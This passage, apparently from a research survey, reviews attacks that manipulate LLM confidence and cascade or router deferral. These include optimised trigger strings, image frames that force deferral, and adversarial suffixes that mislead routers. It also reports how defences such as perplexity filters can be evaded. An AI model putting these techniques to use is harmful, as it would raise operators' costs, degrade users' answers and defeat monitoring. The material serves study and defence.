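Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from each question in order of importance. As they deleted more words, more answers changed, but the models' average confidence stayed within 15 points of its original level, even when most of the words were gone and the question was almost unreadable. A well-calibrated model should have become much less confident.

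Attacks designed to change answers had a similar result. On 137 film reviews that other researchers had altered to fool language models, GPT-3.5's accuracy at judging whether a review was positive fell from 100% to about 86%. Its confidence fell by only 2 to 5 points, so overconfidence rose by 9 to 11 points. The study describes confidence as robust to these edits, but in this case it should have fallen further because accuracy dropped.

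Lowering an overconfident model's confidence can also improve its calibration. When GPT-4o answered the true-or-false questions directly, mixed word edits reduced its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.259 to 0.178. Confidence fell by 6 points, but accuracy probably changed little, because a wrong answer to a true-or-false question becomes right when it flips. On the medical questions, which have four options, the two attacks raised the larger models' ECE in 14 of 16 cases.

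Stated confidence can also fall even when token probabilities do not. On the true-or-false questions, repeated typos lowered Llama 3 8B's stated confidence from 43% to 20%, but the average probability of its chosen option rose from 92% to 96%. A system that monitors only one of these signals could miss an attack on the other.

### Editing the instructions or the worked example

The attacker can also edit the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, or the worked example that shows the model how to reply. These attacks would affect every user of an application, including those whose questions contain no errors. A developer might accidentally introduce one by copying examples from a public collection.

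The table compares the average fall in confidence, in percentage points, across the three targets. It includes only direct answers and answers with reasoning, the two formats tested on all three.

| Attack | Question | System prompt | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 2.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Character edits | 3.5 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Mixed word edits | 4.8 | 11.2 | 9.0 |

Editing the system prompt roughly doubled the effect. One likely reason is that the system prompt contains the request for confidence, and rewording that request can change the score by itself. The system prompt is also longer than a question, so an attacker can make more edits before the text looks too different.

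A few cases largely determine the averages. When the models reasoned before answering the true-or-false questions, mixed word edits to the system prompt lowered Llama's confidence from 92% to 52% but GPT-3.5's by only 3 points.

### Reusable trigger words

Editing every question separately takes many model calls. ConfidenceTriggers, another attack from the same study, instead looks for one string of words that lowers confidence on many questions. It uses a genetic search, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far:

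1. The software makes 20 strings of 20 words each, drawn from a list of about 2,000 words related to uncertainty.
2. It adds each string to the system prompt and measures confidence on 12 random questions in each of the four formats.
3. It keeps the four strings that lower confidence most.
4. It makes new strings by joining the start of one to the end of another, and replaces a fifth of the words in some of them at random.
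5. After 20 to 50 rounds, it tests the remaining strings on a larger sample and picks the best.

The study's formula gives about 36,000 model calls for 20 rounds and about 65,000 for 50. The attacker makes these calls once and can then reuse the string.

The strings this attack selects look like nonsense. A second version uses GPT-4 to write and combine fluent sentences. One result includes the instruction to "respond conservatively to unfamiliar data", which is close to an ordinary instruction to be less confident. A model that lowers its confidence in response is arguably following its system prompt correctly.

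The table compares both versions with a control that uses 20 random words from the same list. It shows the fall in mean confidence, then the share of originally correct answers that changed.

| Text added to the system prompt | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.3 points, 45% | 0.8 points, 6% |
| Optimised words | 10.3 points, 56% | 1.6 points, 7% |
| Optimised sentences | 3.4 points, 7% | 6.7 points, 7% |

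In the control, random words changed almost as many right answers as optimised words did, so most of the changes did not depend on the search. Random words hardly lowered average confidence, however, so the search did find strings that lower Llama's confidence, although the largest fall, 29.5 points, came from the combination of question set and format with the implausibly low accuracy. For GPT-3.5, the optimised words were barely more effective than random ones.

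The fluent sentences also lowered confidence on questions they were not designed for. Those optimised on TruthfulQA for GPT-3.5 lowered the model's confidence by an average of 9.3 points on the true-or-false questions and 5.6 points on the medical ones.

### Why the defences failed

Obadinma and Zhu tested defences that other researchers had developed against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Some rewrite the prompt to try to break the trigger. One has GPT-3.5 paraphrase the system prompt. Another, SmoothLLM, makes five copies of the system prompt, randomly replaces 10% of the characters in each, and takes the majority answer and the average confidence from the five replies.

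The table gives results for GPT-3.5 with the fluent triggers, averaged over three formats and the three question sets. Each figure is how far confidence fell below its level on clean prompts without a defence.

| Defence | Clean prompt | Prompt with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.7 points |
| Paraphrasing | 10.1 points | 12.6 points |
| SmoothLLM | 4.1 points | 7.5 points |

Paraphrasing clean prompts lowered confidence more than the undefended attack did. Paraphrasing also keeps the meaning of the trigger sentences, and that meaning is probably what makes the model less confident. SmoothLLM barely changed the attack's effect. Averaging cannot remove a shift that all five copies share, although a majority vote can remove an error that appears in only one or two. Both defences perturb the prompt, so they can change confidence even without an attack.

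The remaining defences try to block suspicious prompts. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught between 86% and 100% of the prompts in which nonsense words had lowered Llama's confidence. When the attack used fluent sentences instead, the filter caught between 0% and 75% of the prompts, about a quarter on average. LLM-Guard, a commercial-style toolkit, checked for gibberish and usually caught few or none of the prompts with fluent sentences.

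GPT-4 did no better when asked directly whether a prompt tried to lower confidence or contained gibberish. It caught at most 24% of the harmful prompts for GPT-3.5 and, in one setting, wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones. The fluent triggers resemble the cautious language of many legitimate system prompts, so a stricter filter would probably block more legitimate prompts too.

These tests covered only the fluent and nonsense triggers, so they do not show whether a defence such as spelling correction would help against edited questions.

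### Telling a model how confident to be

The researchers optimised attacks only to lower confidence. They expected less success in raising it, because the models' confidence was already high. They also tested 12 short phrases that told the models how confident to be, and some of these raised confidence.

The simplest phrases stated a number. The table shows the models' average confidence when they answered directly and the phrase came after the question.

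| Phrase added to the question | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 95% |
| "I'm 0% Confident" | 22% | 69% |
| "I'm 25% Confident" | 33% | 32% |
| "I'm 50% Confident" | 52% | 53% |
| "I'm 75% Confident" | 75% | 75% |
| "I'm 100% Confident" | 98% | 100% |

When the number in the phrase was 25% or higher, the models' average confidence was close to that number. The models may have interpreted the phrase as a statement of the user's confidence or as an instruction. Neither interpretation justifies reporting the same number, since the phrase proposes no answer and contains no evidence about the question.

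In the per-step format, where confidence started lower, "I'm 100% Confident" raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 69% to 97% but hardly changed Llama's. Some phrases had less effect when the models reasoned first. In that case, average confidence with "I'm 25% Confident" was 83% for Llama and 73% for GPT-3.5. The phrases also usually had less effect in the system prompt, especially on GPT-3.5.

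Adding one plain sentence to the prompt could lower confidence by more than 60 points, while the optimised attacks used thousands of model calls and lowered it by a few points on average. The optimised edits are harder to notice, but an attacker who can add a sentence without anyone reading it has little need for them.

### Nineteen methods under an instruction to be confident

Applications can use token probabilities or agreement among samples instead of a model's stated confidence, but an instruction to sound certain can weaken those signals too. Bakman and colleagues tested this on 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 school mathematics problems. They ran 19 methods of estimating confidence on Llama 3 8B and 16 of them on GPT-4o mini, which does not expose the internal states that the other three require.

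| Family | Methods | What they use |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-based | 7 | token probabilities, from one answer or several |
| Consistency-based | 7 | how far sampled answers agree in meaning |
| Internal | 3 | hidden states or attention patterns |
| Self-checking | 2 | stated confidence and P(True) |

The researchers changed the prompt by adding a chat history of three earlier questions and answers, inserting one or two single-character typos, or telling the model to be confident. For Llama, the instruction began "Be confident in your responses. Avoid hesitation or uncertainty."

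Chat history and typos did little harm to most methods. The main exception was a method based on attention patterns, which got worse when the prompt included earlier questions. Earlier mathematics problems helped some probability-based methods on GPT-4o mini, possibly because they served as worked examples.

Only the instruction to be confident markedly lowered the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how well confidence ranks the answers. The drop was largest for probability-based methods, particularly on GPT-4o mini, and smallest for consistency-based methods. This result does not show that average confidence rose.

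A plausible explanation is that confident wording adds tokens whose probabilities are unrelated to whether the answer is right. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer to one question with 40% probability and a right one to another with 90%. If it puts four stock words before each answer, each with 95% probability, the geometric mean of the token probabilities becomes 80% for the wrong answer and 94% for the right one. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 14, so small differences in wording can more easily make the wrong answer score higher. Methods that compare the meaning of sampled answers largely ignore such words.

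The difference between the two models is harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini received a stronger instruction. Bakman and colleagues had a language model rewrite the instruction over 15 rounds, using 150 trivia questions, to make three confidence methods less reliable without reducing accuracy. The final version told GPT-4o mini to sound certain "regardless of whether the information is actually accurate". This instruction, rather than the model itself, may explain the greater harm.

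That search used one method that relied directly on token probabilities and two that were consistency-based, so the greater resilience of consistency-based methods is not simply a result of leaving them out of the search. An attacker who targeted only agreement between answers might still do more damage, for example with an instruction that makes the model give the same wrong answer every time.

Combining methods could make such an attack harder, because the attacker would have to mislead several signals at once. On ordinary prompts to GPT-4o mini, averaging all 16 scores on a common scale gave a PRR of 0.83 on trivia, compared with 0.77 for the best single method. On mathematics, the average scored 0.67, slightly below the best single method's 0.69. Bakman and colleagues did not test the combinations under the instruction to be confident.

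## Attacks on systems that pass uncertain questions to a stronger model

When a company uses a cheap model's confidence to decide whether to pay for a stronger one, an attacker who can change that confidence can increase the company's costs by lowering it, or keep hard questions from reaching the stronger model by raising it.

### The deferral rule and its cost

A cascade sends every question to a weak, cheap model and then applies a deferral rule to that model's confidence $c$:

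$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} \text{the weak model's answer} & \text{if } c \ge \gamma \\ \text{the strong model's answer} & \text{if } c < \gamma \end{cases}$$

Operators usually choose the threshold $\gamma$ by deciding what share of ordinary questions to defer. To defer 20%, they measure confidence on a sample of these questions and set $\gamma$ just above the lowest fifth of the scores.

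A router chooses between the weak and strong models before either has answered. It is usually a small classifier that estimates from the question how likely the strong model is to give the better answer, then calls only one of them. An attack on a router therefore has to change how difficult the question looks, rather than the weak model's confidence in its answer, which is the target in a cascade.

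If the weak model costs $C_w$ per question, the strong one costs $C_s$, and the cascade defers a share $d$ of questions, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per question} = C_w + d\,C_s$$

In the table, the weak model costs 1, the strong one costs 20, and the small cost of running the router is left out.

| Share sent to the strong model | Cascade | Router |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 19 | 18.1 |
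| 95% | 20 | 19.05 |
| 100% | 21 | 20 |

When the cascade passes on more than 95% of questions, it costs more than sending every question straight to the strong model, because the operator also pays for weak answers that nobody uses. That extra cost is at most 1 per question. Most of the damage is the lost saving, since the operator expected to pay 5 per question and pays 21.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues point out in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that the deferral rule also doesn't account for whether the strong model would do any better. If both models would get a question wrong, deferring it wastes 20.

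### Who gains from moving the decision

Suppose 80 of every 100 questions are easy, and the weak and strong models both get 95% of those right. On the 20 hard questions, the weak model gets 30% right and the strong model gets 80%.

| Situation | Deferred | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | the 20 hard questions | 5 | 92% |
| Attacker forces deferral | all 100 | 21 | 92% |
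| Attacker suppresses deferral | none | 1 | 82% |

A customer can profit from forcing deferral. If the service charges 8 per question, it expects to make a profit of 3 on each. A customer who forces every question to the strong model pays 8 for answers that would cost 20 elsewhere, and the service loses 13 on each. The strong model does not improve the answers in this example, but it would if the weak model made more mistakes on the questions it normally answers itself. A saboteur might also force deferral to raise a competitor's costs or use up capacity that other customers need.

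An attack that stops the system from passing a question to the stronger model hurts the person who asked it, so the likely attacker is someone else who can alter the prompt, such as a malicious intermediary. This attack is easy to overlook because it reduces the operator's costs.

### The Forced Deferral Attack

The uncertainty backdoor described earlier could force deferral, but the attacker has to alter the weak model's weights. In *Forced Deferral*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instead forced deferral by adding a border to the image. They attacked cascades that answer multiple-choice questions about images, with Gemma 4 E2B or Qwen3-VL 2B as the weak model and a larger model from the same family as the strong one.

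The attack shrinks the picture slightly and surrounds it with a frame of coloured pixels. The frame is 16 pixels wide on an image of 448 by 448, so it covers about 14% of the area and leaves the whole picture visible to the strong model. The attacker computes one frame and reuses it on every picture. To compute it, the attacker needs the weak model's token scores, which anyone can obtain if the model is open, but does not need to know the cascade's threshold or how it measures confidence.

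The attacker computes the frame in three steps:

1. The weak model answers questions about unaltered training pictures, and the attacker records its score for every possible token at each position of the answer.
2. The attacker applies temperature scaling to the scores, with a temperature of 3 or 4, to get a flatter set of target probabilities.
3. An optimiser adjusts the frame's pixels until the model's probabilities on framed pictures are as close as possible to these targets, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

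With a temperature of 3, probabilities of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5% become 46%, 18%, 18% and 18%. Their order stays the same, so the target still reflects which answers the model found plausible. A uniform target would give equal probability to every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense as an answer. Liu and colleagues expected such a target to damage the information the strong model needs.

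Their comparison on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, supports the flattened target, but perhaps for a different reason. The table shows the Gemma cascade's accuracy at two thresholds, using answer probability as the confidence signal.

| Target for the frame | Threshold that normally defers 10% | Threshold that normally defers 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.4% | 87.2% |
| Uniform | 72.7% | 84.2% |
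| Flattened | 89.7% | 90.6% |

The uniform target probably failed to lower confidence enough, perhaps because no frame could bring the model close to that target. Accuracy rose by 11.5 points between the two thresholds, much as it did without an attack. If the uniform target had sent nearly every question to the strong model but spoiled the pictures, accuracy would have been similar at both thresholds.

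### Confidence, deferral and accuracy under the attack

The flattened target lowered all three confidence signals that Liu and colleagues tried. The table gives the averages on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images.

| Signal | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen3-VL 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
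| Word overlap among five sampled replies | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

The overlap score understates the last change because it includes each reply's comparison with itself and so cannot fall below 0.20. Without those comparisons, Gemma's overlap fell from about 0.44 to 0.13.

With the most probable token at only 0.04, at least 25 tokens must share the total probability, so much of Gemma's probability had moved away from the option letters. The weak model's answer may well change as a result. This does not matter to the attacker here, whereas the calibration attacks described earlier had to keep the same option on top. A top probability as low as 0.04 could help a defender, because it is unusual enough to trigger an alarm, but an attacker could respond by aiming for a smaller drop that still falls below the threshold.

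With the frame added, the cascades sent nearly every question to the strong model at most thresholds, including thresholds where they normally sent only a small share. Blurring the pictures hardly changed the share sent, and a written instruction to argue against the first choice before answering raised it only moderately.

The attacker also got better answers. The table shows accuracy at the threshold that normally defers 10% of questions. In the last column, the strong model comes from the other family.

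| Weak model | Dataset | No attack | Attack, same family | Attack, other family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | MMBench | 80.2% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | MMMU | 42.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | ScienceQA | 88.4% | 94.9% | 87.6% |

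Accuracy rose by 6.5 to 17.7 points when both models came from the same family. At the prices in the earlier example, the operator's cost per question would rise from 3 to 21.

A frame made with MMBench pictures worked almost as well on the other two datasets. However, every frame was computed using the same weak model it attacked, so these results do not show whether the attack would work on a weak model that the attacker cannot obtain.

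Liu and colleagues tried to remove the trigger by processing the pictures first. Reducing the number of colours had little effect, and random noise weakened the attack only at thresholds that normally defer few questions. JPEG compression helped most but did not restore normal deferral. The paper does not report a test of cropping, which would remove the frame but also the edges of unaltered pictures. An attacker could also avoid this defence by spreading the changes over the whole image. That version of the attack still raised accuracy on MMBench from 74.4% to 86.3% when the cascade used answer probability, but only to 75.2% when it used word overlap.

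### Attacks on text cascades

In many text cascades, a separate small model, called the decision module, reads the question and the weak model's answer and decides whether to accept the answer. FrugalGPT, an influential early cascade of this kind, reported cost savings of up to 98.3% compared with using a single strong model.

Sun, Chen and Li (2026), in *When Efficiency Backfires*, attacked 33 cascades of this type by adding a string of tokens to the end of each question. One part of the string makes the weak model answer wrongly, and another steers the decision module. Tokens that steer the decision module can accidentally correct the weak model's answer, so the search alternates between the two parts. When choosing tokens for the decision module, it gives priority to those that keep the weak model's answers wrong.

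The attacker also sets a pass rate $p$, the share of successfully corrupted answers that should still go on to the strong model. The attacker wants the decision module to accept the wrong answers when $p = 0$, which lowers accuracy, and to pass everything on when $p = 1$, which raises cost. The table shows the results for a two-model cascade that classifies news headlines.

| Attack | Accuracy | Average token cost |
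|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 13.4 |
| $p = 0$ | 23% | 7.3 |
| $p = 0.2$ | 41% | 14.6 |
| $p = 0.6$ | 50% | 18.3 |
| $p = 1$ | 63% | 22.5 |

At $p = 0$, accuracy fell by 55 points while cost fell by 46%, so an operator who watched only spending would think the system had improved. At $p = 1$, accuracy still fell by 15 points, because the added tokens also cause errors in the strong model.

Across all the experiments, accuracy fell by at most 84.6% and token cost rose by at most 148.9%. Both figures are relative to the original value, and they come from opposite settings of $p$, so no single attack achieved both. On the three datasets where Sun and colleagues compared attacks with and without smoothing, the cost attack raised token cost by 38% to 67%.

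An attacker does not need access to the cascade under attack. Strings made on one cascade of open models lowered the accuracy of other open cascades by 29.5 to 45 points and of cascades built from commercial models by 15.5 to 19.5 points. In Sun and colleagues' figures, the commercial cascades' cost fell by 15% to 45% under these transferred attacks, as expected at $p = 0$, although they write that it increased.

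### Whether the weakness is structural

Sun and colleagues argue that cascades are inherently more vulnerable than their strongest model. For a cascade of two models, their argument reduces to one equation:

$$\text{cascade's error rate} - \text{strong model's error rate} = s\,(e_w - e_s)$$

Here $s$ is the share of questions on which the cascade accepts the weak model's answer, and $e_w$ and $e_s$ are the weak and strong models' error rates on those questions. Both systems use the strong model on the remaining questions, so they make the same errors there.

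In the earlier example with easy and hard questions, both models are wrong on 5% of the accepted questions. When an attacker suppresses deferral, $s$ rises from 80% to 100%. The error rates on the accepted questions become 18% for the weaker model and 8% for the stronger one, so the cascade's error rate is 10 percentage points higher. An attack can work by increasing $s$, widening the gap between the models' error rates, or both.

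The attacks on commercial models fit this argument. The table compares each cascade with its own strong model on the same altered questions.

| Cascade | Cascade's accuracy | Strong model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First, attacked with one string | 93.5% → 76.0% | 94.5% → 87.0% |
| First, attacked with another | 93.5% → 74.0% | 94.5% → 89.0% |
| Second | 94.0% → 74.5% | 94.0% → 88.0% |
| Third | 91.0% → 75.5% | 92.0% → 89.0% |

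The conclusion depends on the strong model being at least as accurate as the weak one on the questions the cascade accepts, which is plausible but not guaranteed. In one of the open cascades, the system scored 78% on clean questions and its strong model alone scored 76%, so the weak model must have done better than the strong model on the questions it kept. The equation also doesn't determine how large the weakness is. A cascade with a reliable decision module could lose very little, but the modules in these experiments were easy to mislead. In the same cascade, the share of correct decisions to accept or defer fell from 86.5% to 18%.

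Sun and colleagues tested several defences. The first added random noise to the internal representation of the attacker's tokens, which raised accuracy on the headlines from 23% to only 29% at $p = 0$. Even this small gain overstates the defence's practical benefit, since a real operator would not know which tokens the attacker had added.

The other defences remove suspicious text from the end of the question. They raised accuracy under the same attack to between 41.5% and 50%, still far below the original 78%. Stricter settings stopped more attacks but also interfered with more legitimate questions.

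| What the filter looks for | Attacks stopped, mildest to strictest | Honest questions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable text | 14.5% to 62.5% | 6.6% to 24.8% |
| Hand-written patterns of odd text | 3.5% to 25.5% | 2.0% to 6.5% |
| Few characters per token | 32.0% to 79.0% | 14.7% to 45.5% |

### Fooling a router before any model answers

An attacker can manipulate a router by placing a short string before the question. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, searched for strings that raise the router's score, using only that score as feedback. Their search starts with ten exclamation marks. In each of up to 100 rounds, it picks one position at random, tries 32 other tokens there and keeps whichever gives the highest score. The search doesn't need a question, so the attacker can reuse the same string on every question.

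The tests covered four open routers, with thresholds meant to send about half of the questions to the strong model. One router compares the question with earlier ones, and another uses matrix factorisation to predict how well each model will do. The other two are a small BERT classifier and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B. The table shows how many of the questions meant for the weak model went to the strong one instead.

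| Router | Open-ended questions | Exam questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No question moved from the strong model to the weaker one. When the strong model was GPT-4, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 62–68% to 85–90%. The strange text changed the router's choices but had little effect on the models' answers.

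A string made for one router often worked on another, but less reliably. On exam questions, the success rate ranged from 16% to 82%. *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) improved on this approach by combining several known routers to imitate an unknown one. It also succeeded against commercial routers.

Shafran and colleagues tried their adversarial strings on three commercial services in 2024. On Unify, the strings moved 79% to 91% of the questions meant for the weak model to the strong one, which raised the cost of the whole set to about 1.7 times the original. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings sent every question to GPT-4o, at more than eight times the original cost, and the others had no effect. Success rates were lower on NotDiamond, at 15% to 21%, but it already sent 82% of ordinary questions to the strong model, so it was saving less money to begin with. These services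 may have changed since.

Simply asking the open routers to treat a question as complex did not work well. Most routers are classifiers that do not follow instructions. A general language model acting as a router might obey, and *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) advises against feeding untrusted user text to a router that is allowed to relax its own rules. Operators also retrain routers on past traffic, so an attacker who sends enough carefully chosen questions might bias the next version.

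Attackers can push routers towards the strong model more easily than towards the weak one. *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions with the same four routers. On school mathematics, the strong model scored 58% and the weak one 14%. The table gives the share of questions that changed models and the resulting accuracy, for attackers who could see the router's scores.

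| Router | Accuracy, no attack | Moved to strong | Accuracy | Moved to weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.0% | 98.6% | 57.6% | 74.2% | 18.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | 38.0% | 99.2% | 57.6% | 94.8% | 15.1% |
| Similarity | 38.0% | 89.6% | 56.0% | 71.4% | 21.5% |
| Llama | 33.0% | 85.8% | 54.9% | 10.4% | 33.8% |

Zhang and colleagues suggest that any added text, especially rare words, makes a question look more complex. On the other two question sets, strings designed to push questions towards the weak model made the Llama router choose that model less often.

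### Filters and detectors for routers

Because the strings that Shafran and colleagues found look like gibberish, a filter for improbable text could initially detect them. With a threshold on perplexity, the filter caught 97% of the altered mathematics problems and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones.

The filter failed once the attacker searched for strings that passed it. Shafran and colleagues replaced the router's score $S$ in their search with

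$$S(\text{string}) - \alpha\,\big|\text{perplexity}(\text{string}) - \rho\big|$$

where $\rho$ is the average perplexity of normal questions and $\alpha$ sets how much perplexity matters. The same filter then caught none of the altered problems. The filter relied on a property that the attacker could also measure and control. The change had a price, though, because the new strings moved fewer questions. For the similarity router, the success rate on mathematics fell from 98% to 70%, and for the BERT router on exam questions it fell from 100% to 66%.

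Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard, a detector that learns from examples to distinguish normal questions from altered ones. It pairs each new question with four known normal ones, checks whether the two questions in each pair belong to the same class, and blocks the new question if most of the comparisons indicate an attack. This takes 0.009 seconds. On a set of simple questions, it cut the success rates of three kinds of attack from 86–100% to zero.

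Attackers who know about the detector can sometimes get past it. When Zhang and colleagues included the detector's output in the attack's search, an attacker who could see only scores still failed, but one with full access to the router and detector succeeded 26% to 32% of the time. The detector also misclassified about 4% of genuinely complex questions, and blocking these is harmful because they most need the strong model. The test strings were new but came from the same three methods as the training strings, so the zero result does not measure how well RerouteGuard would detect a different kind of attack.

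### Limits, audits and several signals

Other defences change how the operator runs the system, and most of these lack experimental tests against the attacks above.

| Defence | Tested against these attacks? |
|---|---|
| Limits on each user's share of strong answers | no |
| Alarms for unusual deferral rates | no |
| Random audits | no |
| Majority vote among four routers | yes, and it failed |
| Several confidence signals combined in one cascade | no, but one attack lowered three signals |

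A spending limit caps the loss however much the attacker changes the model's confidence. If the system sends no more than 30% of any user's questions to the stronger model, the cost in the first example cannot exceed 7 per question. Shafran and colleagues suggest adjusting each user's threshold to keep the share of questions that the stronger model answers steady. They note that an attacker could evade this by opening many accounts, and that some honest users ask harder questions.

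When all users share a limit on deferrals, an attacker who forces deferrals can also keep other users' hard questions from reaching the stronger model. Suppose the system defers at most 20 of every 100 questions, starting with those of lowest confidence, and 10 of the 100 come from an attacker who designed them to produce very low confidence. The system defers those 10, which leaves 10 places for everyone else. If a fifth of the other 90 questions are hard, 18 need the stronger model but only 10 can get it.

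Sun and colleagues recommend watching for abnormal escalation. Alarms should detect unusually low escalation as well as unusually high, since their accuracy attack reduced the use of the strong model. Alarms also need a realistic baseline, because heavy use of the strong model is not proof of an attack. *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, 2026) found that routers increasingly default to the most expensive model as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do. Ordinary typos can also make a threshold miss its target.

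Random audits can reveal suppressed deferral because they do not depend on confidence. The operator sends a random 2% of the accepted questions to the strong model and compares the answers. In the first example, this adds 0.32 to a cost of 5. If the models normally disagree on 5% of accepted questions and an attack raises this to 18%, 200 audited questions would produce about 36 disagreements instead of 10. An audit finds the problem only after users have received the wrong answers, and it can miss an attack on a few important questions.

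Checking for forced deferral takes even less computation in a cascade, because both models have already answered every deferred question. If their answers suddenly start to agree more often, many of the deferrals are probably unnecessary. An attack that also changes the weak model's answer, as the image border may do, could hide this pattern.

Using several confidence signals doesn't help if one attack can move them all together, as the image border did. When Zhang and colleagues let four routers vote, attacks still succeeded at least 99% of the time, because strings made for one router also misled the others. Their test used only questions that all four routers classified as simple. Shafran and colleagues found that strings transferred less well on exam questions, so a vote might offer more protection there.

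How a system combines its confidence signals also affects which attacks are easier. If it accepts the weaker model's answer only when every signal is high, an attacker can force deferral by lowering just one. If one high signal is enough, the attacker must lower all of them to force deferral, but can prevent it by raising just one. The operator therefore has to decide which attack would do more harm.

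Some newer cascades use better signals to reduce mistakes on ordinary questions. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, add an estimate of the strong model's confidence, so that the system can consider both models' confidence before it runs the strong one. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I know what I don't know*, train the small model so that its confidence is a better guide to when to defer. Either method could make an attack harder, but better deferral on ordinary questions is not evidence that it does.

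Research on "learning to defer", which trains the rule that decides whether a model or an outside expert should handle each input, addresses attacks directly. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) trains this rule against the worst small change to each input. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, in *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, extend the approach to systems that learn to predict and defer together. Both papers offer theoretical guarantees, but these cover small changes to an input, and the attacks on language models add a whole frame or a string of new tokens.

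## Estimating confidence from deliberately altered inputs

The deferral systems in the previous section rely on a confidence score computed from one version of the prompt, which may not reveal that a small change would alter the answer. Several methods therefore vary the prompt and lower confidence when the answer is unstable. These methods produce a confidence score, whereas the stability and sensitivity measures described earlier test an existing one.

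Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, with a token probability of 95%. Software then rewords the question in ten ways and asks the model each version. Seven replies are "Canberra" and three are "Sydney", so the estimated confidence in Canberra is 70%. Asking the original question ten times might have produced "Canberra" every time, giving an estimate of 100%.

The 70% is only a rough estimate. With ten paraphrases and a true agreement rate of 70%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/10}$, or about 14 percentage points. Agreement can also differ from the probability of being right. If the model is correct on only 55% of the questions where seven in ten replies agree, its confidence score on those questions should be 55%. Measuring that accuracy requires questions with known answers.

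### SPUQ

An early version of this idea for language models came from Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*. Their method works in four steps:

1. It makes several altered prompts by paraphrasing the question, adding meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, or changing the system message. One call to ChatGPT writes all the paraphrases.
2. It can also change the temperature.
3. It collects an answer $y_0$ to the original prompt $x_0$ and an answer $y_i$ to each altered prompt $x_i$.
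4. It measures how similar the other answers are to $y_0$.

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

Here $s$ is a similarity score from 0 to 1, and the weight $w_i$ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a paraphrase that strays from the original counts less. If the seven prompts that led to "Canberra" have weights of 0.9 and the three that led to "Sydney" have weights of 0.6, confidence rises from 70% to $6.3/8.1 \approx 78\%$.

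In one example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will turn 60 before Kendrick Lamar and answered "No" with 92% probability. The right answer is "Yes". GPT-3 answered "Yes" to two of four paraphrases of the question and "No" to the other two, so SPUQ's confidence was 50%.

SPUQ can instead average the model's confidence in each answer, but that would have failed here. The useful signal was that the five answers disagreed, yet their probabilities were all between 83% and 97%, with an average of 92%.

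SPUQ cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about half on average compared with the baselines, across five GPT and PaLM models and four question-answering datasets. On a summarisation task, using SPUQ instead of sampling from unaltered prompts lowered ECE from 0.393 to 0.214 for GPT-3 and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT. The gains levelled off at about five altered prompts.

Some of the improvement probably came from the higher temperature. Gao and colleagues chose the settings using 30 development questions, and in their GPT-4 example, all five tuning runs resulted in a higher temperature. More randomness lowers agreement on nearly every question, which reduces the ECE of an overconfident model even if it doesn't help identify wrong answers. However, the correlation between confidence and accuracy also improved in most cases, and lowering every score equally would not improve it.

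### CaliDist and the response to distractors

*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) adds misleading text to the prompt instead of preserving its meaning. The method applies mainly to questions with fixed options. After the model answers, software creates a distractor in one of three styles for each option the model did not choose.

| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Assertion | "Wikipedia claims that the answer is" a rejected option |
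| Probe | "Do you think the answer could be" a rejected option? |
| Sample corruption | "This should be the most likely answer", added to the text of a rejected option |

The assertion and probe prompts also tell the model to use its own reasoning instead of relying on the hint.

The method then computes two kinds of instability from the $k$ distracted prompts:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j:\,y_j \ne y_0} p_j \qquad\qquad \delta = \Big|\,p_0 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j} p_j\Big|$$

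Here $p_0$ is the model's original confidence and $p_j$ is its confidence in the answer it gives to distracted prompt $j$. The first measure, $\mu$, is high when the model often switches to another answer and is confident in it. The second, $\delta$, is the change in average confidence. They combine into a reliability score $r$, which then scales the original confidence:

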